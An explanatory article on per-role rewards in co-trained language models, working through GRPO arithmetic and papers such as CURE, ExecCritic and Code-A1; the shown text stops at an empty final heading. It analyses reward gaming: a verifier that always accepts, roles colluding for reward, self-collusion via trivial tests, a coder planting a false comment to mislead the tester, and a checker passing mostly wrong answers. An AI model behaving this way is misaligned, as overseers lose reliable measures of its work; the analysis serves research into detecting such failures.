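# Separate rewards for each role in co-trained language models: coder and tester, solver and verifier, proposer and solver

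## What a role reward is and how it can part from the final task

Developers often split a task into roles, each filled by a separate language model or by a separate prompt to the same model. For example, one role may write a program while another writes tests for it, or one may solve a mathematics problem while another checks the solution. In co-training, developers train two or more roles together, so that each learns from what the others currently produce. They can score every role by the final result alone, or give each role its own score, called a role reward.

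The usual argument for giving each role its own reward is that a shared reward allows free-riding, where an agent that contributes almost nothing gets the same credit as the rest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 papers, benchmarks and systems, lists free-riding as a main hazard of shared rewards. A role reward gives a more specific signal, but the solver's and verifier's rewards can both rise while the pair gets no better at the final task. Final task success means the result the designers want, measured on problems and answers that the trained roles do not control. Researchers have mostly studied this problem on open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to frontier systems.

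### From a reward to an update

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. To train it by reward, developers sample outputs (called rollouts), score them, and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Around 2022, the score usually came from a learned reward model, a second model trained on human preferences. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that developers then found they could bring out long chains of reasoning without a learned reward model, by checking only whether the final answer was right.

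Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. Suppose a model attempts one problem four times and gets the first and last attempts right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, and since each reward lies 0.5 away from it, the standard deviation is 0.5 too. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

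advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update makes the two right attempts more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, and a clipping rule limits the incentive to change the model much in one step. If all four attempts earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that problem. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the update reinforces a pointless paragraph in a correct solution along with the rest.

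### One baseline per role

With several roles, designers must choose which outputs to average over. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, February 2026) showed that using a single average for the whole team can cause problems. Its agents all receive one shared reward for the final answer rather than separate role rewards, but the arithmetic applies to both.

In an invented example, four runs at one question end with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each output from a successful run has an advantage of +0.58 and each output from the failed run has −1.73. Suppose the search agent wrote one output in one of the successful runs and three in the failed run, because runs that go badly tend to involve more searching. Its four outputs then have an average advantage of about −1.15. The update makes most of the search agent's outputs less likely, whether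 or not the searching caused the failure.

Feng and colleagues also derived the effect on the size of the updates. With μ and σ for the team's mean and standard deviation, and μₖ and σₖ for those of agent k's own outputs, the common baseline multiplies the expected squared size of that agent's gradient by

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

apart from a correction term that they found to be much smaller in practice. In the invented case the factor is 2.33. Their remedy is to normalise each agent's rewards by its own mean and standard deviation. The search agent's one success then has an advantage of +1.73 and its three failures −0.58 each, which sum to zero, and the factor becomes 1.

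The experiment used a three-agent search team, in which a verifier decides whether the evidence suffices, a search agent fetches more, and an answer agent writes the reply. Each agent had its own Qwen2.5-7B model. After training with the shared baseline, the team never called the search agent, and its average accuracy was 28.0%, against 42.1% for a single model trained alone. Per-agent normalisation raised the team's accuracy to 43.8%. Using only each agent's own mean gave 39.1%, and using only its own standard deviation gave 42.9%, so the standard deviation mattered more than the mean.

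The paper's headline result for search is a 15.2% relative improvement, but about three quarters of that comes from this one collapse. In the other three search set-ups, the gain was between one and two and a half points. On mathematics, with a solver and a verifier built on Qwen3-4B and 8B, the gain was between two and five points. The evidence therefore supports per-role normalisation mostly as protection against a bad failure, with a modest gain otherwise.

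The case for separate baselines is even clearer when each role has its own reward. If rewards average 0.9 for the verifier and 0.2 for the solver, nearly every verifier output would score above the pooled mean and count as good, whatever its quality.

### Shared weights and separate weights

Normalising by role does not require a separate model for each role. In *EnvACE* (2026), one model acts in an environment under one role label and rehearses under another, and the trainer subtracts a different mean for each role. Whether roles share weights determines which parameters each role's update changes.

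*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared training one adapter (a small set of added weights) for all roles with training a separate adapter for each type of role. The base models were frozen Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and all roles shared a reward for the final answer. Separate adapters learned faster in nearly every matched pair and usually reached a higher peak.

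Part of the reason is that the training code averaged the loss over each output's own tokens. On mathematics, a role with short outputs, such as an evaluator or an answer-picker, therefore contributed well over an even share of the shared gradient, while the solving roles learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues reweighted one shared run by output length, it learned almost as fast as the matching run with separate adapters, but it also lost accuracy after its peak, as that run had. They trained each configuration only once, so small differences between configurations mean little.

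### Checked rewards and judged rewards

A verifiable reward comes from a mechanical check, such as running tests, compiling a proof or matching an answer key. A judged reward comes from a language model that scores an output, usually against a written rubric. Some systems can use either kind. *EnvACE*, for example, uses a mechanical evaluator or a model with a checklist, depending on the task.

A judge can score work that no program can check, but the judge may be wrong. According to Zhang's survey of orchestration traces, a judge from the same model family as the model it scores can drift along with that model until the score carries no information.

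Even a "verifiable" reward can be wrong, because a program can pass every available test and still fail on an input that the tests omit. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a case designed to go wrong. They asked Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to rewrite a string of digits by given rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The example shows that a model can earn nearly full reward from a mechanical check while almost always failing the task, though it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

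### A verifier that always says "correct"

The same thing can happen between two roles. Suppose a solver answers ten questions, gets four right, and presents all ten answers as correct. A verifier then labels each answer "correct" or "wrong". The designers could reward the verifier for agreeing with the solver or for matching an answer key.

| Verifier's behaviour | Score for agreeing with the solver | Score for matching the key |
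|---|---|---|
| Says "correct" every time | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Accepts the right answers, catches three of the six wrong ones | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Accepts the right answers, catches all six wrong ones | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The two rewards rank the verifiers in opposite order. Suppose training starts from the middle row with agreement as the reward. Any rollout that accepts a wrong answer scores higher than one that rejects it, so the updates move the verifier towards the top row. Its reward rises from 7 to 10 while its correct verdicts fall from 7 to 4. This is an example of drift, in which a role's reward holds steady or rises while its contribution to final task success, or its adherence to its job, declines.

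Now suppose the solver earns a point for each answer that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts everything, all of the solver's attempts earn the same reward, its advantages are zero, and no update pushes it towards a fifth right answer. The verifier would lose points by rejecting anything. Both roles get full marks, and the pair still gets four questions right. This is collusion, in which two roles settle on behaviour that earns both of them reward but does not serve the final task. The term does not imply a plan or intention. In the game that *PROVE* (2026) analyses, accepting work without evidence is the response that maximises reward, "not a malfunction of the model".

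Scoring verdicts against the answer key reveals a verifier that always says "correct", but does not by itself fix it. If every sampled verdict on a question is "correct", all the verdicts earn the same reward with or without the key, so GRPO has no difference to reinforce. Such a verifier also scores higher against the key as the solver improves, without learning anything. Once the solver gets nine questions right, the verifier scores nine as well.

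### Five checks on a role reward

Designers can tie a role's reward to a reference, meaning trusted material from outside the loop, such as human-written tests, expert scores or known answers like the answer key in the toy case. In *$V_1$* (2026), ground-truth tests determine both the solver's reward and whether the verifier's scores were right. (Where a proposer role writes the training problems, designers may also use a data gate, a filter that decides which problems enter training.) Moya and colleagues give a formal reason for wanting outside material. With a fixed checker, the training log would be the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong, because correctness never enters the log, so no monitor that reads only the log can tell the difference. A partial reference can still help a lot. When Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of accepted answers for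 correctness and used the results to correct the updates, the digit model reached 95.2% correct, against 97.2% when they checked all of them.

Another check is to evaluate the combined system on problems the roles never saw in training, because each role's own score can overstate or understate how well the system performs. In one workflow, Zeng and colleagues paired a generator with an evaluator that could send answers back for revision. On mathematics, the trained generator's first attempts were less accurate than those of a model trained alone. But at 1.7 billion parameters, with separate adapters, the whole loop scored 57.6% on 1,412 validation problems, against 49.9% for the model trained alone. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same problems to pick each run's best checkpoint.

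A final evaluation may not show when training went wrong, so designers can also track the gap between a role's reward and measured correctness during training. Let p be the share of outputs that the checker accepts and q the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 50% to 70%, the reward rises but correctness drops from 30% to 24%. Correctness falls whenever 1 − q shrinks by a larger factor than p grows. Tracking this requires correctness labels, so designers still need a reference to check outputs against.

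Removing or swapping one reward or one role tests which part of a design produces its gains. Every workflow that Zeng and colleagues trained improved on its untrained version. But when they put a model trained alone in every role of the untrained workflow, it matched or beat the trained version of two of the three workflows. Only the generator–evaluator loop with separate adapters did better. They then replaced that loop's trained evaluator with a fixed rule that retried any answer that hit the length limit. The rule did about as well as the evaluator at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, though not at 0.6 billion. The evaluator had largely learned to spot unfinished answers, which was useful but not what its name suggests.

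The remaining check measures how the final result changes when one role's contribution is removed from a particular run. According to Zhang's credit-assignment survey, a sound version must return to the same state just before the contribution, substitute a stated replacement, let the rest proceed under the same rules, and compare the average final rewards. Feeding the same text back to the model may not restore that state, since a web page or a tool's memory may have changed. A judge's opinion about which role helped is only a stand-in for this measurement until someone has calibrated the judge against it. Some designers use the difference in average final reward as the role's reward, which is removal-based credit. The verifier that always says "correct" has a contribution of zero, whatever its reward, because the pair still gets four questions right when automatic acceptance replaces its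 verdicts.

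## Coder and unit tester that share weights: CURE

CURE trains one language model to write both programs and unit tests, using a different prompt for each. Each unit test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should print. Wang, Yang and colleagues introduced the method in June 2025 in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. They applied it to Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and to Qwen3-4B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers.

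A test can be much easier to write than a program, because the tester can pick a small input and work out the answer by hand. In one problem from the paper, the task is to split a list of numbers into three consecutive parts so that the sum of the parts' first numbers is as small as possible. After training, the 14B model proposed the input 2 3 4 1 with the answer 6, from the parts [2], [3, 4] and [1]. It found the answer by listing the three possible splits, which needs no general algorithm.

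### One round of training

For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The trainer runs every program on all 16 tests and on the problem's reference tests, which come with the training data. The results form a grid of passes and failures, with a row for each program and a column for each test.

A program's reward is the number of reference tests it passes. The trainer also labels a program correct if it passes all of them and wrong otherwise, and it uses those labels to score the 16 generated tests. It then updates the same weights on the programs and on the tests in turn, normalising each role's rewards separately.

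The generated tests do not affect the coder's reward. If they did, the model could earn a higher reward by writing easy tests for its own programs. Code-A1 uses opposing rewards to prevent this kind of self-collusion.

### Reward precision

In best-of-N selection, the model writes N programs and a set of tests, and developers keep the program that passes the most tests. Wang and colleagues wanted to reward tests that make this choice reliable, so they target reward precision, the probability that a correct program passes more of the generated tests than a wrong program does.

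They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Three quantities then determine the outcome:

- p_u is the share of generated tests that are correct.
- p_01 is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

Take one correct program, one wrong program and one test. The correct program gains a point on its rival if the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which happens with probability p_u(1 − p_01). It loses a point if the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which happens with probability (1 − p_u)p_00. In all other cases the two programs tie. The correct program's expected lead per test is therefore

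μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

If μ is above 0, the lead tends to grow with each test, and reward precision approaches 1 as the number of tests increases. If μ is below 0, the wrong program tends to pull ahead, and adding tests makes the choice worse. For positive μ and m tests, Wang and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to fall below its mean, to show that

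reward precision ≥ 1 − exp(−μ²m/8)

With μ at 0.5, this guarantees a probability of at least 39% with 16 tests and 96% with 100. The bound is loose because each test changes the lead by −1, 0 or 1, and for that range the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality has a 2 where the paper has an 8. Using the 2 raises the guarantee for 16 tests to 86%. In both versions, a larger μ reduces the number of tests needed, which is why Wang and colleagues train the tester to increase it.

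Selection can work even when most tests are wrong. Suppose only 30% of tests are correct and wrong programs pass half of the correct ones. If the answers are long numbers, a wrong program will rarely print the same wrong number that appears in a wrong test, so p_00 might be 5%. Then μ = 0.15 − 0.035 = 0.115, and selection improves with more tests. If every answer is yes or no, a wrong program and a wrong test agree much more often. With p_00 at 50%, μ falls to −0.20. Wang and colleagues list problems with only two possible answers and ambiguous problem statements among the cases where selection can fail.

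The proof also makes a less plausible assumption, that the tests are independent draws and equally likely to catch a given bug. Suppose a program fails only on very large inputs. The tester's prompt suggests starting from an input that the model can reliably handle, so the model may write only small ones. The program would then pass every correct test, so its p_01 would be 1 and its μ could not be positive. More tests of the same kind would never expose the bug, even if μ were positive on average.

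### Scoring a single test

The trainer estimates μ for each test from that test's column in the grid. It counts the test as correct if every correct program passes it, and it estimates p_01 and p_00 from the share of wrong programs that pass. Multiplying the estimate of μ by the number of wrong programs, which is the same for every test on a problem, gives the reward. If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. Otherwise, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

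Suppose the coder has written four programs for the problem of cutting a list into three parts. Programs A and B are correct. Program C adds up the three smallest numbers, even though the first part must begin with the first number in the list. Program D triples the smallest number. The last column shows a simpler reward, which gives 1 to any test that all correct programs pass and 0 to the rest.

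| Input and expected answer | A and B | C | D | CURE's reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 3 1 2, answer 7 | pass | fail | fail | 2 | 1 |
| 2 3 4 1, answer 6 | pass | pass | fail | 1 | 1 |
| 5 5 5, answer 15 | pass | pass | pass | 0 | 1 |
| 2 3 4 1, answer 7 (wrong) | fail | fail | fail | 0 | 0 |
| 4 1 1 1, answer 3 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | −2 | 0 |

The test 5 5 5 is correct but useless, since even program D passes it. The simpler reward still gives it full marks. If these five tests formed one group, GRPO would give this test an advantage of +0.82, the same as the test that catches both wrong programs. Training would then do nothing to encourage difficult inputs, and trivial ones are easier to get right. Under CURE's reward, the useless test has an advantage of −0.15, compared with +1.36 for the test that catches both wrong programs.

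The test with the wrong answer 3 for the input 4 1 1 1 comes from the same oversight as program C's error. It gets the lowest reward because it would help wrong programs beat correct ones in selection. The other wrong test would not, because no program passes it.

The paper's formula does not produce these rewards. It multiplies together one term for each of the 16 programs, and the term is zero for every wrong program. A single wrong program therefore makes the product zero, which removes the part of the formula that should reward good tests. As printed, the formula gives the test that catches both wrong programs a reward of 0, the same as a test that every program fails. The derivation in Appendix A has the same error. The paper's explanation in words makes clear that the product should include only correct programs, as it does in the table.

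The corrected formula still needs a special rule, such as skipping the problem, for when all 16 programs are wrong. Otherwise, a nonsensical test that every program fails would count as correct, because no correct program fails it, and would earn the full 16 points. Such problems may not be rare early in training, since the untrained 7B model solved only 21% of the CodeContests evaluation problems at the first attempt.

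### Whether better tests led to better programs

Wang and colleagues trained the 7B and 14B models for 350 steps on about 4,500 of the easier problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and then evaluated the models on five benchmarks. Averaged over the two models, test accuracy rose by 37.8 percentage points and one-shot code accuracy by 5.3 points. The accuracy of best-of-16 selection, with 16 programs and 16 tests, rose by 9.0 points.

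Best-of-16 selection evaluates both roles together, because it requires a correct program among the 16 and tests that can pick it out. Comparing it with one-shot accuracy gives some idea of what the tests contribute. Averaged over the two models and five benchmarks, selection added about 8 points to one-shot accuracy before training and 11.5 points after. More than half of the 9.0-point gain in best-of-16 accuracy therefore matches the improvement in one-shot accuracy, and selection accounts for the remaining 3.7 points.

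That is a small improvement for a 37.8-point rise in test accuracy. On LiveBench, the 14B model's test accuracy rose from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the benefit of selection fell from 15.3 points to 12.7. This may be partly because a better coder leaves fewer mistakes for selection to fix. These differences are also noisy, since Wang and colleagues ran best-of-16 only once per benchmark. Test accuracy is also a poor measure of a tester, because it gives the useless test 5 5 5 full credit. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), notes that tests can become better at ranking programs while some of them remain incorrect.

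Changing only the tester gives cleaner evidence of its effect. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the programs and found that using the trained 4B model's tests instead of GPT-4o-mini's own raised best-of-16 accuracy by 5.5 points on average. With GPT-4.1-mini as the coder, the gain was 1.8 points. The trained 4B model was also a better tester for these coders than the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the benefit came at least partly from the training.

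For the 4B model, CURE changes the tester's reward to discourage long reasoning. Among tests with above-average reward, those shorter than the median get a positive score and longer ones a negative score. All other tests get the score of the longest good one. If three good tests took 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, their scores before rescaling would be +1,000, 0 and −1,000, and every bad test would also score −1,000. An excellent test can therefore get the same score as a wrong one just because the model reasoned for longer. This pulls the role reward away from μ. The 4B model's tests still became more accurate on all five benchmarks, and its test-writing responses shrank to 64.8% of their former length. Its best-of-16 accuracy improved by less than 2 points on average.

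Wang and colleagues also trained the 14B model with the simpler reward for 100 steps and evaluated it on LiveBench. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward. If the share of correct tests were the same in both runs, μ would be a little under 0.06 higher with CURE's reward. The simpler reward produced weaker tests, but the tester did not write only trivial ones, since wrong programs still failed more than half of the correct tests.

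Another run trained only the coder, and the model did not become better at writing accurate tests, so sharing weights was not enough to transfer skill from coding to testing. The ablations do not include separate models for the two roles, so they do not show whether sharing weights helped or hurt.

### Training without ground-truth code

The paper's main claim, repeated in the NeurIPS 2025 version, *CURE*, is that CURE needs no ground-truth code. This is accurate, but CURE still needs reference tests, which decide the coder's reward and label every program that the tester learns from. Some earlier methods trained testers on known correct solutions, which are expensive to collect. CURE uses the coder's own attempts instead. Liang and colleagues use CURE as an example of a system that has reference supervision without reference code.

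These reference tests come from outside the training loop. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) describes CodeContests as a collection of problems, submissions and tests from contest platforms such as Codeforces and AtCoder. Human contest organisers have therefore already largely decided what counts as a correct answer.

Gaps in the reference tests also distort the tester's rewards. Suppose the only reference test for the three-part problem is 1 2 3 12, with the answer 6. Program C passes it, so the trainer labels C correct. The best test in the table, 4 3 1 2, now fails a program labelled correct, so its reward drops from 2 to 0. The weaker test, 2 3 4 1 with the answer 6, still earns 1 because it accepts C and rejects D. The updates would then favour the weaker test because the better one finds a bug that the reference test missed. Program C would also receive the full reward.

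How often this happened in CURE is unclear, but another group, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), saw room to improve the dataset, CodeContests. They used a system of language-model agents to write better tests and released a new version of the dataset. They argue that test cases for contest problems are often hard to obtain and that their quality determines how accurately anyone can evaluate a program.

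Once trained, the tester can partly replace the reference tests. Wang, Yang and their co-authors trained Qwen2.5-14B for 150 steps with tests from the trained 4B model as the only source of reward. Code accuracy, test accuracy and best-of-16 selection improved about as much as they did with reference tests. This second stage needed no labels, but the 4B tester had learned from labelled programs, so the process as a whole still depended on human-written tests.

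*ACE* (2026) goes further in removing references. One model alternates between writing programs and writing inputs meant to crash them or make them run forever, and all supervision comes from the results of running the programs. Training therefore needs no expected answers, but a program can print the wrong answer every time without triggering a failure, as program D would.

### ExecCritic: tests for repairing software

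*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) also rewards tests that separate good code from bad, but applies the idea to repairs in whole software repositories. A Test agent reads a bug report and the faulty code and writes a test, which must fail on that code. A Repair agent then writes a patch. If the patch fails the test, the Repair agent sees the output and can revise its patch up to five times, but it can't see or change the test. A patch that passes goes straight to final evaluation by the official tests, which neither agent ever sees. Both agents use Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a larger model than those in CURE, and Tao and colleagues trained them separately.

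To score a test during training, they ran it on the faulty code, on the project's actual fix and on up to eight other patches that the official tests had already marked right or wrong. They measured how well the test separated those patches by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right patches that pass and the share of wrong patches that fail. The main reward levels are:

| Result | Test agent's reward |
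|---|---|
| The agent submits no valid test | −0.2 |
| The test does not fail on the faulty code, or does not pass on the actual fix | 0 |
| The test does both, with balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The test does both, with balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| The test does both and separates the patches perfectly | 1.0 |

Suppose there are four right patches and four wrong ones. A test that accepts all the right patches and rejects three of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 and earns a reward of 0.5. A test that accepts all eight patches can still earn 0.2 because it detects the original bug, whereas CURE would give it no reward. ExecCritic does use ground-truth code, since a test that rejects the actual fix earns no reward, however well it separates the other right patches from the wrong ones.

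The Repair agent earns 1.5 if its first patch passes both the training test and the full official suite, and 1.0 if it needs revisions to pass both. A patch that passes only the training test earns 0.2, and a usable patch that fails the training test earns 0.1. The training test is one of the official tests. When Tao and colleagues used generated tests as the training tests instead, the trained system's final success rate was 70.9% rather than 72.6%.

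Tao and colleagues ran the evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. They kept the Repair agent fixed and varied the source of the test. The table shows the percentage of bugs each combination resolved.

| Source of the test | Untrained Repair agent | Trained Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained Test agent | 57.3 | 64.6 |
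| Trained Test agent | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Official tests | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Tests from the untrained Test agent did more harm than good, whichever Repair agent received them. Only 22.2% of its attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the actual fix, so the Repair agent often revised its patch to satisfy a mistaken requirement. Training raised the figure to 62.2%, and the tests became useful. The trained pair gained 11.4 points over the original agent, 7.1 from better first patches and 4.3 from the tests. The full system also used more computation than the original agent working without tests. Each result averages three repair runs that reused a single test per bug, so the averages do not reflect variation between the Test agent's attempts.

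Tao and colleagues would prefer a single model for both roles, because it would be simpler to deploy and could transfer skills between testing and repair. They trained the roles separately partly because joint training might lead to "degenerate coordination", in which the roles adapt to each other rather than to the bug report.

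## Coder and tester with opposing rewards: Code-A1

Unlike ExecCritic, *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) trains a coder and a tester together and gives them opposing rewards. The coder gets a higher reward when its programs pass the tester's tests, and the tester gets a higher reward when they fail. Each role has its own model. The tester also reads the program before testing it (white-box testing). In black-box testing, it would see only the problem statement.

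A coding problem in the paper shows why reading the program might help the tester. The task is to find every distinct triple of numbers in a list that adds up to a target. One of the coder's programs passed all the tests in the dataset, but it could return the same triple twice. Early in training, the tester also missed this bug. Later it proposed the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0. The only correct triple is −2, 1, 1, and the faulty program repeats it.

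### One round of training

For each problem, the coder writes eight programs. For each program, the tester writes eight suites of five tests. Each test is a function call with a predicted result. The trainer runs every call on a reference solution that comes with the problem, and discards duplicates and calls that crash the reference solution. If the prediction is wrong, the trainer replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test, but the error still lowers the tester's reward. The coder therefore never has to satisfy a mistaken test if the reference solution is right.

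The trainer also keeps a "Mistake Book", a record for each problem of the tests that the coder's programs have failed. A test enters with a count of one. Further failures raise the count, passes lower it, and the trainer deletes the test when the count reaches zero. The coder has to keep passing these old tests, which should stop it from reintroducing bugs it has already fixed. The trainer does not use the old tests for about the first 37 of the 111 training steps, because the model must first work through the whole dataset once.

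### The two rewards

Let h be the share of Mistake Book tests that a program passes, and n the share of a new suite that it passes. Let v be the share of the suite's tests that are valid, meaning that they run, are not duplicates and predict the right answer. The rewards are

coder's reward = (h + average n) / 2

tester's reward = αv + (1 − α)(h − n + 1) / 2

The average in the coder's reward is over the eight suites written for that program. The weight α sets the balance between validity and difficulty, and is 0.5 in the main experiments. If the Mistake Book has no tests for the problem, the coder's reward is the average n, and 1 − n replaces the fraction in the tester's reward.

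Suppose a program passes three of four old tests and three of five new ones, and the tester predicted four of the five answers correctly. Then h = 0.75, n = 0.6 and v = 0.8. The tester's reward is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.575, or about 0.69. If the other suites gave the same pass rate, the coder's reward would be 0.675.

In the term h − n, h cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean, because the trainer compares suites written for the same program and h is the same for all of them. The term therefore doesn't reward the tester for writing tests that are harder than the old ones, which is how Wang, Yan and colleagues explain it. The only lasting effect is the division by two, which halves the weight of difficulty relative to validity. With α at 0.5, a test that makes the program fail adds 0.10 to the tester's reward while the Mistake Book is empty and 0.05 once it has entries.

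The next table shows what one test in a suite of five adds to the tester's reward once the Mistake Book has entries. The baseline is a test that the program passes and whose answer the tester got wrong.

| Test | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, program passes | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Wrong answer, program fails the corrected test | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Right answer, program fails | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

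The tester gets no reward for working out answers when α = 0, and none for finding bugs when α = 1. Setting α = 1 favors simple inputs, because their answers are easier to get right. Even at α = 0.5, a simple test with a certain answer earns more on average than a test that exposes a bug, unless the tester can correctly predict the harder test's answer more than half the time.

The experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models are consistent with this. Wang, Yan and colleagues gave testers a composite score, the accuracy of their tests multiplied by a mutation score, which is the share of small faults deliberately added to a program that the tests detect. With α at 0.5, the composite score was 7.14. With α at 0, training was unstable and the score was 3.94, lower than the 4.35 of a tester with only supervised training. With α at 1, the tester ended up writing trivial tests, which inflated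 the coder's reward, and the coder learned little from them.

### Small gains in code

The evaluation averages accuracy over three code benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem. All models are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Model size | Untrained | Dataset's tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

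In the self-play baseline, one model writes both the programs and the tests, and it cannot see the programs when it writes the tests. At 7B, Code-A1 scores 0.33 points higher than this baseline and 0.35 points higher than ordinary training on the dataset's tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues report one result per setting and don't estimate how much results vary between training runs. In *MAS-OPD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained several other coding systems five times each and found standard deviations of roughly 0.5 to 2.2 points on single benchmarks. Their models and benchmarks were different, and Code-A1's average over three benchmarks should vary less, but chance could still easily produce a gap of a third of a point. Code-A1 does come first in eight of the nine combinations of model size and benchmark, which is some evidence of an advantage, although the three benchmarks at each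 size evaluate the same trained model.

The paper describes the dataset's tests as human-annotated, but the dataset is KodCode-V1, which is called "synthetic" in the title of its own paper, so people may not have written those tests. The comparison shows that Code-A1 can match training on an existing test suite, but it is weaker evidence of how Code-A1 compares with careful human testers.

The tester's results are also close to those from self-play. At 7B, the composite score is 19.74 for Code-A1 and 19.52 for self-play, compared with 14.72 before training. With five samples, Code-A1's tests were more accurate than self-play's at every model size but detected fewer of the deliberate faults (53.1% against 55.6% at 7B). The lower detection rate weakens the claim that reading programs makes the tester better at finding bugs, at least on this benchmark.

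Wang, Yan and colleagues also used the tester's tests, written from the problem statement alone, to pick the best of 16 programs from the trained 3B coder. Selection raised accuracy from 66.15% to 67.45% with the untrained tester and to 67.81% with the trained one, so most of the gain did not require training the tester.

### Removing parts of the design

The ablations use the 1.5B models.

| Setting | Code average | Composite test score |
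|---|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Tester cannot see the program | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| Tester does not predict answers | 56.59 | 2.43 |
| No Mistake Book | 55.78 | 6.99 |

Hiding the program lowered the coder's performance the most. Removing the Mistake Book also hurt the coder but barely affected the tester, which makes sense because the Mistake Book is meant to stop the coder from forgetting.

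Removing predicted answers had the opposite effect. The coder lost only 0.36 points, because the reference solution supplies the correct outputs, but the tester's accuracy fell to 11.2%, below the untrained model's 16.3%. A developer who wanted only a better coder could probably leave out predicted answers, but the resulting tester would be of little use on problems without a reference solution.

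Another experiment trained a new 1.5B coder by ordinary GRPO on fixed tests. Its code average was 55.40 with tests from the untrained tester, 56.22 with tests from the supervised tester, 56.75 with tests from the Code-A1 tester, and 56.23 with the dataset's own tests. Only the tests differed, so this is fairly direct evidence that Code-A1 improved them. But even the weakest set raised the coder's average by more than 4 points from 51.21 before training. Training on the Code-A1 tester's fixed tests came within 0.2 points of full co-training, so adapting the tester as the coder learns seems to add little to the coder's score.

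### Would a single model collude with itself?

Wang, Yan and colleagues chose separate models because they expected a single model to exploit access to its own code by writing trivial tests, which they call self-collusion. They expected the model's reward for passing code to offset its penalty for weak tests. The earlier work they cite is about models that tamper with their rewards, not about a coder and a tester that share weights.

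Whether the offset exists depends on how the trainer assigns credit. A simple example has one program and one test suite, with α at 0.5, an empty Mistake Book and every answer predicted correctly.

| Result | Tester's reward | Coder's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program passes all five tests | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Program fails two of them | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

If the trainer applies only the tester's reward to the tester's tokens, the harder test suite earns more reward, even if the same weights also wrote the program. The easier suite earns more only if the trainer rewards the tests with the sum of both roles' rewards. A pass rate of n then adds n to the coder's reward and subtracts (1 − α)n from the tester's, a net gain of αn, so easier tests increase the sum whenever α is above zero. GRPO with role rewards does not normally add the rewards this way, because programs and tests are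 responses to different prompts and the trainer compares them in separate groups.

When the coder and tester share weights, updates that favour passing programs might also indirectly change how the model writes tests, perhaps by teaching it a general tendency to write code and tests that agree. The reward does not make this inevitable, and it would take an experiment to find out whether it happens.

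*Code-A1* does not include that experiment. Its appendix on self-play confirms that the baseline never sees the candidate programs, and none of the paper's results come from a single model that does. At 1.5B, the code averages leave one combination empty:

| Models | Tester cannot see the program | Tester sees the program |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 55.88 | No result |
| Two separate models | 55.00 | 56.95 |

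When the tester could not see the program, two models did slightly worse than one. The improvement came from letting the tester read the code, and we cannot tell from these results whether that required separate models. Self-collusion was a reason for the design and may well be real, but these results do not establish it.

Even with separate models, the coder can benefit from weak tests in one way. Code-A1 runs each program on new tests that the tester wrote after reading it, so a program that elicits easier tests gets a higher reward. For example, a false comment that duplicates have already been removed might distract the tester from a bug. The tester's reward works against this, and the Mistake Book adds some tests shared by all programs for a coding problem. The self-play baseline avoids this weakness because the trainer runs every program on every suite.

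### A shared model that reads its own code

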